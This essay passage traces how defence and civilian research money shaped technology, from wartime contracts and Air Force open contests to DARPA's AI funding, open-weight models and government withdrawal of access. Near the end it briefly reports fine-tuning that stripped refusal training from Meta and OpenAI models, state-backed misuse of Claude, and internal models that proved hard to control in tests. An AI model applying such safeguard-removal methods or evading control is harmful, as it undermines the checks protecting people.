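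The team applied this to 26 industries in 26 countries, mostly rich ones, from 1987 to 2009. When predicted defence money rose by 10 percent, total government research money in the industry rose by about 1 percent, and private research rose by about half a percent a year later. This implies that each 1 percent increase in public research money raises private research by roughly half a percent.

The researchers also used a French government survey of firms from 1980 to 2015, which records how much defence research money each firm received. They compared years when a firm received more money with years when the same firm received less. The results vary with the data.

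| Data | Rise in private research after 10 percent more public research money |
|---|---|
| Industries in 26 countries, 2019 version | 4.3 percent |
| Industries in 26 countries, 2020 revision | 5.2 percent |
| French industries | 3.5 percent |
| French firms | 1.2 percent |

All of these estimates point to crowding in, though the one for individual French firms is only just distinguishable from zero. It may be lower than the industry figures because funding one firm also prompts its rivals to do more research, which only the industry figures include.

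Many people still quote the 4.3 percent estimate from the November 2019 version of *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*. It is the estimated rise in private research spending when public research money for firms increases by 10 percent. The baseline model in that version allowed for the size of each country's economy. In August 2020, Moretti and colleagues also allowed private research in each country to follow its own long-run trend, and their preferred estimate rose to 5.2 percent. The published article gives 5 to 6 percent. ITIF, a Washington think tank, misreads the older figure as the effect of 10 percent more defence research money, which is only part of the public money the estimate covers.

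A percentage of private research can be a large or a small sum. The extra private money for each public dollar is the percentage effect multiplied by the ratio of private to public research:

extra private dollars per public dollar = 0.518 × (private research ÷ public research)

In the average industry in the sample, private research spending is about twelve times public research spending, so a public dollar brings in about $6 of private money. In the US aerospace industry in 2002, private research spending was $5.3 billion and public spending was $4.3 billion, so a public dollar brought in only about 64 cents. In France, the firm-level estimate is 85 cents for each public euro. The $6 figure comes from industries where the government spends very little, so it is a poor guide to the industries where the military spends most.

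The researchers tested several ways in which the result could be wrong. The most serious is that firms might do more research after an attack because they expect bigger weapons orders, whether or not the government pays for the research. If so, private research should also follow the military's spending on equipment and wages. It did not, although the researchers say they can't fully exclude the possibility. This test seems to count against Ruttan's view that procurement did more for technology than research contracts did, but it covers the years after 1987, when the armed forces mattered less as buyers than they had for the first integrated circuits. It also measures research spending, whereas Ruttan's argument was about falling costs. The researchers cite a 2013 study by Mirko Draca, who found that US firms patented more and did more research when their military procurement contracts grew.

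Military research spending has a small positive effect on productivity. US defence research spending rose by a third between 2001 and 2004, and Moretti and colleagues estimate that this raised the country's annual productivity growth by 0.005 percentage points, or about 1.5 percent of its previous rate. They also found that public research money in one country raised private research in the same industry in other countries, so some of the benefit went abroad. Private research had no such effect on other countries, or a negative one. The researchers suggest this may be because governments more often require publication or fund more basic research.

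They warn that their findings don't show defence is the best use of public research money, because they did not compare it with other kinds of public research. Their measure also counts only research that firms carry out, so it would leave out ARPA's grants to universities. When they added public money for universities and government laboratories to the model, they found no clear effect on what firms spent a year later, but most of what ARPA paid for took much longer than that to reach any firm.

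### Wartime contracts and the space race

Before the Second World War, the US federal government paid for very little research outside agriculture. In 1940 the engineer Vannevar Bush persuaded President Roosevelt to set up a committee of civilian scientists to organise weapons research, which became the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) a year later. By 1945 the OSRD had signed more than 2,200 contracts with firms and universities, worth over $9 billion in today's money, for work on radar, sonar, rockets, early computing and mass-produced penicillin. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight US patents.

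Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, used the office's archives to trace what happened in the places that received the money. They studied clusters, each covering one field of technology in one county, such as electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT did much of the radar research. They measured the share of each cluster's 1940s patents that came from the wartime contracts, and compared high-share and low-share clusters from 1930 to 1970.

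Before World War II, patenting followed the same trend in the clusters that would receive the most wartime money and in those that would receive none. By 1970, the first group was producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than the second. In Middlesex County, electronics patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back almost to their old level, and then climbed to ten times that level by 1960. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) reports that the effects lasted until at least the 1970s.

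Their explanation for this persistence resembles the history of the chip industry around San Francisco. Military money gave the clusters their start, but people the office had never paid did most of the later work. The growth did not come mainly from inventors and firms that had held wartime contracts, or from patents that built directly on wartime inventions. New firms started up, others moved in, and patenting spread across more organisations. Employment and the number of new firms also grew in related industries. Later federal money helped, but the clusters did not depend on it.

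This result may overstate what the money caused, because Bush's office chose the best laboratories and the most promising fields, and electronics might have taken off in Massachusetts anyway. The matching trends before 1940 make this less likely but can't rule it out, because a field can grow at an ordinary rate until just before it takes off. Gross and Sampat also compared US patents with foreign ones and found that by 1970 American patenting had grown over 50 percent more in the fields with the most wartime money. But the war had wrecked many foreign laboratories, which would also widen the gap in the fields that mattered for war.

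The study also doesn't show how much the country gained in total, because a firm that moved to Middlesex County was a loss to the place it left. Gross and Sampat stress that the contracts widened the differences between regions.

*Moonshot* (2023), by Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley, studies the next great surge of public research money, NASA's spending on the race to the moon. Kantor and Whalley needed counties that received NASA money for reasons other than their economic prospects, so they used declassified American intelligence reports on Soviet space technology to find counties whose inventors had patented similar technology before the space race began. Those counties were in a position to win contracts once the government decided to catch up with the Soviet Union.

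Manufacturing output, employment and investment grew in the space-related industries of those counties. Gross and Sampat, citing a 2022 version of Kantor and Whalley's paper, describe the estimated effect of each public dollar as large. But in the 2023 version, Kantor and Whalley concluded that the gains were about the same size as economists' estimates for other kinds of government spending. If space research had larger benefits, they did not appear in local manufacturing.

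The two results are hard to compare because one study counts patents in many fields and the other counts factory output in a single field. Wartime research also covered electronics at an early stage, when many uses were still undiscovered, while much of the space programme's hardware had only one customer.

### Defence research against civilian research

Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens compared military and civilian research spending in *The Returns to Government R&D*, a 2023 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. They reviewed post-war budget decisions at five federal agencies, including the Defense Department, NASA and the NSF, and excluded changes in research funding that Congress had made in response to the economy. They then tracked business productivity for years after each remaining change.

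Increases in non-defence research funding led to higher productivity, but only in the long run. Fieldhouse and Mertens put the return at 150 to 300 percent, which would mean the government spends far too little on it. They found no comparable gain after increases in defence research funding.

This result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that the military drove post-war growth. It is consistent with the evidence of crowding in, because private firms can spend more on research without making the economy noticeably more productive. It is also consistent with the tiny productivity effect that Moretti and colleagues calculated for 2001 to 2004, which is too small to detect in national statistics. Much defence research money pays for developing and testing particular weapons, work that few civilian firms can use.

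This result doesn't rule out economic returns from some defence research. National figures include few large changes in the defence budget, and the effects of each are hard to separate from those of a war or the end of one. An average over the post-war period also combines a few small, loosely managed programmes, such as ARPA's computing office, with missiles and bombers that cost many times as much, so a very high return on the small programmes could disappear in the total. But if economic growth is the only aim, these figures favour giving the next research dollar to a civilian agency.

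### Open contests against set topics

Averages like these leave out how the military spends its money, which the earlier history suggests is important. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) uses a reform at the US Air Force to test whether this matters. One of the four researchers, Jason Rathje, worked for the Air Force.

The reform changed part of the Small Business Innovation Research programme, through which federal agencies pay small firms for research. Normally the Air Force announced a precise topic, such as an electrically conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft, and firms competed to work on it. In May 2018 it added open contests, in which a firm could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need. Both kinds of contest ran at the same time, with the same scoring and sometimes the same judges.

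Three officials scored each proposal, on its technology, its team and its commercial prospects. The Air Force added up the scores and funded proposals from the highest total down until the money ran out. Firms just above and just below the cutoff were almost equally good, but only those above it received awards, so the award is the likely reason for any large difference in how they did later. This method is called a regression discontinuity design. Firms never saw their scores, and no single official could move a firm across the cutoff, since 81 percent of applicants had at least one score on the "wrong" side of it.

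The researchers followed 2,283 firms that had applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award before. In simplified form, they estimated:

outcome = *a* × (won) + *b* × (won an open contest) + the effect of the firm's rank + the effect of the contest

Winning a contest with a set topic lowered a firm's chance of getting a later military contract outside the programme by an estimated 8.6 percentage points (*a* = −8.6), but this estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The effect of winning an open contest was 20 points higher (*b*), so an open award raised that chance by 11.4 points (*a* + *b*).

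| Outcome by January 2023 | Effect of winning an open contest | Effect of winning a set-topic contest |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the programme | +11.4 points | None detectable |
| Venture capital investment | +12 points | None detectable |
| A new patent | +8.9 points | Negative, weak evidence |
| A patent drawing on an unusually wide range of fields | +7 points | None detectable |
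| More awards from the same programme | None detectable | Positive, weak evidence |

The set-topic awards were worth about $150,000 each and lasted nine months, while the open ones were worth about $50,000 and lasted three. When the Air Force raised the open award to $75,000 in one round, the researchers saw no meaningful difference, so the money is unlikely to explain the results. They think that a small open award gives a firm a reason to find a customer inside the armed forces and something to show investors. The prospect of later orders also helps, as it did for Texas Instruments in the 1950s. The researchers cite Belenzon and Cioaca (2021), who found that research contracts lead firms to invest more of their own money when they can expect orders to follow.

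Open contests also attracted a different kind of applicant, which might have explained the whole difference in results. Before applying, 9.7 percent of the firms in open contests had received venture capital, compared with 2.3 percent in the others. Howell and colleagues found that younger and smaller firms did not account for the results. Among the 507 firms that had first applied to a set-topic contest and later to an open one, winning the open contest raised the chance of a military contract by 15.1 percentage points. The effect on venture capital in this group was too uncertain to support a conclusion once the researchers allowed for the firms' age, size and technology.

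The third check compared set-topic contests with one another. The researchers measured how broad each topic was by having software compare the wording of the proposals, since widely differing proposals suggested that the topic had left firms more choice. Winners on broad topics went on to patent more than the losers did, while winners on narrow topics patented less. This comparison is useful because the contests belonged to the same programme and were run in the same way, so the main difference between them was how tightly the Air Force had described what it wanted.

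The direction of these results is more certain than their exact size. The researchers advise caution about the 11.4-point estimate because its margin of error is wide. They calculated that hidden differences between applicants could, at worst, account for about half of the gap in later contracts and venture capital between open and set-topic awards. They matched later contracts to the firm, not to the technology, so a firm might have won an award for one product and later sold the military another.

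The reform had already spread before a journal published these results. In 2022 Congress required every participating part of the Defense Department to hold at least one open contest a year under the programme.

### The Small Business Technology Council's objections

The Small Business Technology Council (SBTC), a trade group for small technology firms, defended the set topics when the Air Force asked for its comments. The SBTC was responding to an earlier working paper that estimated the effect of an open award at 7.5 points for military contracts and 5.4 points for venture capital, so some of the group's complaints no longer apply.

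The council's main statistical objection was that firms with venture capital were more likely to win open awards and would have raised more of it anyway. Comparing winners with narrow losers in the same contest largely answers this, because the losers had investors too. In the published study, the researchers also controlled for earlier venture capital, patents and military contracts, and the estimates barely changed.

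The council also noticed that the raw figures seemed to show the opposite. In the working paper, 32.4 percent of firms in set-topic contests later won other military contracts, compared with 14.8 percent in open ones. Open awards can still have the larger effect, because firms that enter set-topic contests often have military customers already and win many contracts whether or not they get the award. Suppose that 32 percent of both winners and narrow losers in set-topic contests later get a contract. The award would then have made no difference. If 20 percent of winners and 9 percent of narrow losers in open contests later get one, the award would have raised the rate by 11 percentage points, even though a smaller share of firms won contracts.

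The council's objections to the choice of outcomes are harder to dismiss. It argues that the right test is whether a military programme manager chooses to spend money on the technology, in what the programme calls a Phase III contract. By its count, the Air Force's Phase III contracts grew from $391 million in fiscal 2018 to $855 million in 2020. They came to $359 million in the first three quarters of 2021, a third less than in the same period a year earlier, and the council blames the fall on the move to open contests. But a fall over nine months can have many causes, and the council says that awards from 2017 to 2019 had not had time to mature. Nobody has compared the Phase III contracts of winners and narrow losers.

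It also says that the Air Force does not exist to attract venture capital or produce patents. A patent discloses the invention to rivals, and a product sold around the world gives the United States no military advantage. Some of the firms have foreign investors. These are reasonable concerns for an air force, which may need a coating for one aircraft that no civilian will ever buy. But when the question is how military money helps civilian technology, the spread of inventions beyond the military is the benefit to measure. The two sides disagree partly about what the programme should achieve, and estimates of its effects cannot settle that.

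### What the designs cannot measure

All these methods estimate an average effect across many similar cases. They need some firms, counties or industries that received the money and others that did not. That makes them unsuitable for an invention such as TCP/IP, which the whole world ended up using.

The methods used in these studies would miss much of the benefit of a technology like TCP/IP. Moretti and colleagues removed worldwide year-to-year changes in each industry's research and used only the differences between countries, so that they wouldn't mistake a worldwide boom for the effect of one government's spending. But anyone in any country could use TCP/IP for free, so most of its benefit would be part of the worldwide change they removed. Gross and Sampat count patents, and nobody patented TCP/IP. Howell and colleagues followed firms for three to six years, but TCP took six years just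 to get from publication to adoption as a Defense Department standard.

Average returns are also hard to estimate when a few projects return far more than the rest. In an invented example, 999 of every 1,000 research projects return $1 for each dollar spent, and the other returns $2,000. The average return is then about $3. A study of 500 projects has a 61 percent chance of including no such success, and its estimate would then be $1. If it included one, the estimate would be about $5. Both estimates are wrong, and a larger study would help only if it were very much larger.

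Howell and colleagues mostly measured whether a firm won any later contract. This keeps one very successful firm from dominating the result, but it also hides how much that firm matters. Their sample included Anduril, a maker of military drones and software whose first US government contract was an open award in 2019. By 2023 it had won at least $756 million in military contracts, yet in the main results it counts as much as a firm with one small later contract. Anduril already had venture capital when it won the award, so even in this case nobody can say what the $50,000 award changed.

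The best evidence of whether a single invention depended on military funding is still whether somebody else was close to it. Davies and Pouzin had working packet networks within a few years of ARPA, so packet switching would have spread eventually without the Defense Department. Open protocols that anyone could use were less certain to spread, because telephone carriers favoured X.25 and governments favoured OSI. Without ARPA's money, one of those might have become the standard, and no statistical study can estimate how long the web would then have taken to appear.

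## Who funds artificial intelligence and who can experiment with it

From the 1960s to the 1990s, the US Defense Department paid for most American research on artificial intelligence (AI). Private companies now pay for most of it, and AI's first mass customers were civilians rather than soldiers. AI is therefore a test of how far private firms can develop a general-purpose technology, and how much they owe to public money spent decades earlier.

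### Defence money and the university laboratories

The field's first grant came from a private funder, the Rockefeller Foundation. In 1955 the mathematician John McCarthy asked it to pay for a summer workshop on machine intelligence at Dartmouth College, and it gave $7,500. IBM and Bell Laboratories had already supported some of the earliest work. But IBM's interest declined, and an internal report from about 1960 argued against broad support for AI, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999).

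The military funded early AI research in small amounts. The Air Force paid for Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems in logic. At MIT, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started their AI project in 1957 through a verbal agreement with the head of a military-funded laboratory, who gave them "a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch".

ARPA (DARPA from 1972) greatly increased AI funding after it set up its computing office in 1962. The office gave its usual large, loosely supervised grants to MIT, the Carnegie Institute of Technology and Stanford. It spent $2.3 million a year on MIT's Project MAC, and about a third of that went to AI, with few specific objectives. Allen Newell, who had worked on Logic Theorist, later wrote that support on this scale "had not been in our wildest imaginings".

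Funding conditions for artificial intelligence tightened after 1969. The Mansfield amendment required defence-funded research to have a military purpose, a British report in 1973 cast doubt on the whole field, and DARPA moved money from robotics to projects with a clearer mission. Many people call this period the first "AI winter", but Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* argues that the research community grew steadily through the 1970s.

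### Strategic Computing and what it missed

DARPA returned to AI on a large scale in 1983 with the Strategic Computing programme, which spent an extra $1 billion on computer research over ten years. Defence money dominated federal support in those years, according to National Research Council figures.

| Year | Federal AI research ($ million) | Defense Department's part ($ million) | Defense share | Share for basic research |
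|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 106 | 89 | 84% | 42% |
| 1986 | 252 | 218 | 86% | 32% |
| 1988 | 274 | 229 | 84% | 31% |

The programme had a master plan, unlike the grants of the 1960s. Better chips would go into faster computers, which would run the AI software for a driverless Army vehicle, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-planning system for the Navy. All three needed expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules taken from human specialists. DARPA wanted a general expert system that could hold 30,000 rules and apply 12,000 a second, and it hired two start-ups, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build its tools. Neither built a general system, and both went back to customising software for individual clients.

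Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the programme, none of which lasted. They conclude that the programme never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised. Expert systems and computer vision, which had looked most promising, disappointed most. Speech recognition and language programs met or exceeded their goals, and the programme proved that computers with thousands of processors working in parallel were practical. By some accounts, one planning program's help with logistics in the 1991 Gulf War justified everything DARPA had spent on AI during the programme. Roland and Shiman advise supporting a broad range of abilities at this stage of research and leaving others to combine them.

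The plan also left out two technologies that later mattered a great deal. One was computer networking, whose DARPA manager chose to keep it out of the programme, although DARPA kept funding it separately.

The other was neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units. They learn by adjusting the strength of the connections until their answers fit a set of examples, so nobody writes rules for them. DARPA commissioned a study of them that drew on some 250 presentations over five months and was published as MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989). Federal agencies were then funding the subject only "at low levels", but the DARPA official who sponsored the study predicted that neural networks would bring the next major advance in computing. In November 1988 the agency announced that it would spend $33 million on them over 17 months, as the Los Angeles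 Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported. That is about $23 million a year, or 8 percent of what the federal government spent on AI research in 1988.

More money would probably not have brought the breakthrough much closer. *ARPA and SCI*, an essay on Roland and Shiman's book, cites the explanation of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that computers of the time were thousands of times too slow and datasets thousands of times too small. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 18 to 24 months, a thousandfold gain takes 15 to 20 years and a 4,000-fold gain takes 18 to 24. With 1988 as the starting point, neural networks should have begun to work well between 2003 and 2012.

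### Shared tests and driving contests

DARPA's most useful contribution may have been a way of comparing results. In 1971 Larry Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years to developing programs that could understand speech. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy program came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them, but nobody had agreed in advance on how to test it. Some DARPA managers thought the whole effort had failed, and the agency dropped the planned second phase.

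When large-scale funding resumed in 1984, DARPA and the researchers first agreed on the tests. Every team worked on the same task with the same recordings, and a government standards agency scored the results. According to an abstract published by the AAAS (2011), an American scientific society, the method began as protection against fraud but also lowered barriers to entry and sped up communication. Cambridge University, AT&T and a French laboratory took part, and many groups joined without DARPA money. Successful methods quickly spread to every participant. Critics replied that everyone then tried much the same approach, which reduces the value of having many trials.

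Speech recognition reached the public through people who had worked on the first programme. James and Janet Baker, graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, used only the statistics of which sounds and words follow one another, ignoring grammar and meaning. They later joined IBM, found it slow to make products, and founded Dragon Systems in 1982. The company relied partly on DARPA contracts until 1997, when it released a dictation program that recognised continuous speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words.

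Driverless vehicles developed in a similar way. Strategic Computing's eight-ton vehicle could lose the edge of the road because of shadows, low sun or dirt that trucks had tracked onto the tarmac. In 2004 DARPA offered a $1 million prize to any team whose driverless vehicle could finish a desert course of about 140 miles, and the best one covered a little over seven miles. The next year five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, and Stanford's won $2 million. Google hired several participants for the project that became Waymo, its robotaxi company.

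*ARPA and SCI* concludes that Waymo would not exist without the contest. That is plausible for the company but less so for the technology, because a German team under Ernst Dickmanns had already driven from Munich to Denmark in 1995 with a computer steering most of the way.

### Video games, web pages and company laboratories

The breakthrough came in 2012, when three researchers at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, trained a large neural network to recognise objects in photographs. In an annual contest, its first five guesses missed the right label for 15.3 percent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 percent for the next-best entry. Krizhevsky trained the network in about a week on two graphics cards made for video games. The 1.2 million training pictures came from the web, and the contest's organisers had paid thousands of people online to label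 them.

The graphics cards and the photographs were made for purposes other than AI. Video game players had paid for chips that did many simple calculations at once, which neural networks also need, and people had put pictures on the web for their own reasons. The contest used the same format as DARPA's speech tests.

DARPA also funded this kind of research. In 2009 it started a programme called Deep Learning, the name for neural networks with many layers, and paid university groups, including one at Stanford. An earlier DARPA project on software assistants led to the start-up that made Siri, which Apple bought in 2010. But company laboratories soon took the lead. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a network design that relates each word in a text directly to the others, and nearly all current language models use some version of it. OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT,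 built on that paper and trained its models largely on text from the web.

For about ten years the companies shared their methods freely, much as the iron makers of Cleveland had. They then shared less, as Meyer's account of collective invention would predict. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, design and training data, citing competition and safety.

### What companies and the military spend now

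Three companies' capital spending, mostly on data centres and chips, is enough to show the difference in scale from defence spending. The companies' 2026 figures are plans they announced early that year. The defence figures are budget requests, which cover research as well as purchases.

| Spender | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $131 billion | about $200 billion |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | $91 billion | $175–185 billion |
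| Meta | $72 billion | $115–135 billion |
| US Defense Department | $1.8 billion for AI | $13.4 billion for autonomous systems |

The comparison is rough because the companies' totals include warehouses and ordinary computing, the department's figure for 2026 is mostly for drones and other vehicles, and secret programmes are missing. Even so, the three companies invested more than twenty times as much in 2025 as the department requested for autonomous systems in 2026.

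### Was Ruttan wrong about private firms?

In 2006 Ruttan asked whether private entrepreneurs could be relied on to develop major new general-purpose technologies. "The quick response is that it cannot!" he wrote. Such technologies usually need decades of support before they become profitable, the gains spread to too many other people, and managers rarely have money they can leave invested for ten or twenty years. He also admitted that such technologies are hard to foresee. If he had been writing in the mid-1970s, he would have attached little importance to the AI research that DARPA was funding. In 2006 he expected the next great general-purpose technology to come from molecular biology.

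The recent history of AI seems to contradict the argument that general-purpose technologies need military funding. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 and paid for its research through years of losses. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Investors were evidently willing to wait for returns, even though rivals shared some of the benefits. AI also had no equivalent of the large early military orders that brought down the price of integrated circuits.

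Ruttan's defenders can point to AI's earlier history. The National Research Council reports that IBM and AT&T set up small AI programmes in the 1950s but scaled them back when it became clear that fundamental research might not produce anything marketable for more than a decade, while federal agencies kept funding the research. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2024) similarly notes that today's products often rest on seed money from the Defense Department, although nobody involved intended to create them.

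Defence money also supported earlier work that contributed to the 2012 breakthrough. The standard method of training neural networks became widely known through a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams, who thanked the US Office of Naval Research and the System Development Foundation for funding. The foundation's money came from the sale of the System Development Corporation, which had written the software for the SAGE air defence network. Defence agencies supported Ivan Sutherland's early work on computer graphics. A DARPA-backed service that made small batches of chips for researchers helped with one of the first graphics processors.

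If slow computers were what held neural networks back, then anything that made faster chips arrive earlier also made AI arrive earlier by about as much. In that case, the military chip orders of the 1960s mattered more to AI than DARPA's small budget for neural networks. But it is unknown how many years those orders saved, and commercial buyers soon took over the chip market.

On balance, Ruttan was right about the early decades but not the later ones. Firms began investing heavily once a single researcher could get a striking result in a week on equipment that a student could afford. Private laboratories had also made some of the early advances. Yann LeCun developed networks that read handwritten digits at Bell Laboratories in the late 1980s, and banks used them to process cheques.

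There is less evidence that the public money had to be military. Hinton left the United States for Canada in 1987, partly because he disliked depending on military funding, and continued his work there with civilian funding. From 2004, a Canadian research institute funded a small international group on neural networks, when few others were interested. Civilian money was enough to sustain this research, but a single example cannot show that it would have been enough to build the field.

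### Who can try things out

Training a leading model from scratch costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations can attempt it. Trying a new use for a finished model can cost a few cents. Many of the people who do this have no connection to the companies that made the models.

| Group | What they can change | Who can cut them off | Rough cost of a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of chat services and paid interfaces | Their instructions and data | The provider or a government | Cents |
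| Builders of agents | The program around the model and the tools it can use | The provider, if the model runs on its computers | Cents to hundreds of dollars |
| People who modify open-weight models | The model itself | Nobody, once they have a copy | Tens to thousands of dollars |

A paid interface lets a program send text to a company's model and receive the answer. An agent is a program that lets a model take actions, such as running commands or sending messages, and use the results to decide what to do next. In November 2025 Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published an agent that people could run on their own computers and control from messaging apps. The agent, later renamed OpenClaw, became one of the most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub within months, and OpenAI hired Steinberger in February 2026. One person's experiment can also hurt others. Security researchers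 found hundreds of malicious add-ons in OpenClaw's public catalogue.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In early 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues took such a model from the Chinese company Alibaba and trained it further on 1,000 questions with worked solutions from a Google model. The extra training took 26 minutes on 16 chips and cost less than $50. On some competition mathematics problems, the resulting model beat one that OpenAI had released a few months earlier. The researchers also changed the method for determining when the model stopped reasoning, which no paid interface would have allowed.

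### How much people use open-weight models

Estimates of how much people use open-weight models depend on which users are counted. OpenRouter, which passes requests to hundreds of models, examined 100 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of OpenRouter's traffic. More than half of that was role-play and storytelling, a use that companies had hardly promoted. Another investment firm, Menlo Ventures, surveyed businesses and put the share at 11 percent, down from 19 percent a year earlier. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which sells the closed Claude models.

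OpenRouter attracts developers who like to switch between models, so its figure is probably too high for the whole market. The Menlo figure covers large companies, which often prefer to buy a supported service. Neither figure includes models people run on their own machines. Frank Nagle, who had earlier estimated the value of Apache with Greenstein, studied OpenRouter's data with Daniel Yue and found that closed models cost users about six times as much as open ones on average, though many users still paid for them.

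The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. A year earlier, using a different method, it had put the gap at about a year. In late 2026 the leading open-weight models were Chinese and still some months behind. These comparisons use only models that companies have released, so they understate how far open-weight models trail the strongest models.

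### Who can withdraw access

The US government showed in 2026 that it could cut off everyone's access to a closed model. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company could not restore until 1 July, Lawfare reported in October 2026. OpenAI limited the initial release of another model at the government's request. An executive order in June had called for a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

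For those nineteen days, anyone who had built a product on the two models had to find a substitute, while people running open-weight models on their own machines did not. The episode resembles the years when the Defense Department could degrade the civilian GPS signal, except that GPS users knew how large an error they had to design around.

Companies may also restrict access themselves. Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones internal. Both companies had internal models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had proved hard to control in tests. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and said it might slow down. If companies did keep their best models internal, outsiders could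 look for uses only for older ones, and a small approved group would again choose the uses, as on the ARPANET.

### The arguments over openness

Those who favour open-weight models argue that nobody can predict the best uses, so the more people who can change a model, the better. The best evidence that wider access helps comes from biology. In the late 1990s the US National Institutes of Health negotiated agreements that gave academic scientists easier access to certain patented, genetically engineered mice. *Of Mice and Academics*, by Fiona Murray, Philippe Aghion and colleagues, compared later research on those mice with research on similar mice whose access terms had not changed. Follow-up research on the mice covered by the agreements increased, more of it came from scientists new to the subject, and it covered a wider range of topics.

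Critics can answer that a bad experiment with a mouse, unlike one with AI, seldom harms strangers. They add that paid interfaces already provide most of the benefit, since a student can try an idea on a closed model for a few cents, while the provider can still stop a criminal. But the June withdrawal showed that the same control also affects people who have done nothing wrong.

Critics of openness argue that dangerous abilities spread and nobody can recall them. Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but people with the parameters can reverse that training. In 2023 Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and colleagues did this to a Meta model for less than $200. The provider of a closed model has more options. When Anthropic found in 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude to attack about thirty organisations, it closed the accounts and warned the victims.

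Defenders of open models reply that this case involved a closed one. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues also removed the safeguards of an OpenAI model in 2023, using ten training examples and less than 20 cents of access to the company's paid interface. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that open models should be judged by the risk they add beyond closed models and ordinary web searches, and that existing studies had not shown how large that risk was. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues did this with texts related to biological weapons in 2025, and their models withstood long attempts to teach them the subject afterwards. The models could still use such information when it was included in a request.

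Most of this evidence concerns models much weaker than those of late 2026. Releasing a model that writes stories adds little risk, and letting many people experiment with it is clearly valuable. But if open-weight models keep following closed ones within months, they will soon match the systems that employees described to Axios with concern, and nobody will be able to withdraw them. A small chance of very large damage can outweigh the benefits of even inexpensive trials, so the case for releasing a model depends on what it can do. The delay between closed and open models is useful mainly as time to fix vulnerabilities found with the closed ones.

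### The military as a customer

Armed forces now buy AI that companies developed for civilians. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed business decision-makers at AI firms. The respondents found the Defense Department an attractive customer despite its purchasing rules. They wanted quick awards, contact with the people who would use the product and freedom to change it along the way, and they disliked fixed requirements. Bowne served in the US armed forces while writing the thesis and wanted to help the department improve its purchasing, but the preferences he found fit the results of the Air Force's open contests.

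Some companies or their employees have objected to military uses of AI. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to find objects in drone video, after about 4,000 employees signed a protest letter. Other firms took over the work, and by 2025 the ceiling on Palantir's contract had risen to about $1.3 billion.

In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI's revenue that year was about $13 billion, so the full $200 million, if paid in one year, would have been about 1.5 percent of it. A customer that small can't steer the technology by ordering more, as the sole buyer of the first integrated circuits could.

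The US defence department can still use the powers of a government. Early in 2026 it demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the defence secretary said he would label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same day. Anthropic sued, and the first court rulings were split between the two sides.

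## Predicting which technologies will improve and spread quickly

How fast a technology improves and how fast people adopt it are separate questions. Minitel reached millions of French homes and then changed little. The civilian GPS signal became several times more accurate overnight in 2000, yet most of the economic gain came a decade later. Researchers have usually studied improvement through records of cost and performance, and adoption through surveys and sales data.

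### Extending past trends in cost

The simplest forecast assumes that a technology's cost will keep falling as it has so far. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested this on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, each with 10 to 39 years of data. The study fitted six formulas to the data up to a given past year, then compared their forecasts with what happened next. The learning curve, in which cost depends on cumulative output, did best. A general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage every year, was close behind.

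The two formulas give similar forecasts because output usually grows at a steady rate. If cumulative output doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, the cost falls by 20 percent every two years, and the data alone can't separate the effect of output from the effect of time. This matters for judging the effect of military orders. If cost depends on output, the Air Force's purchases made chips cheaper sooner, but if it depends only on time, chips would have become cheaper just as quickly without them.

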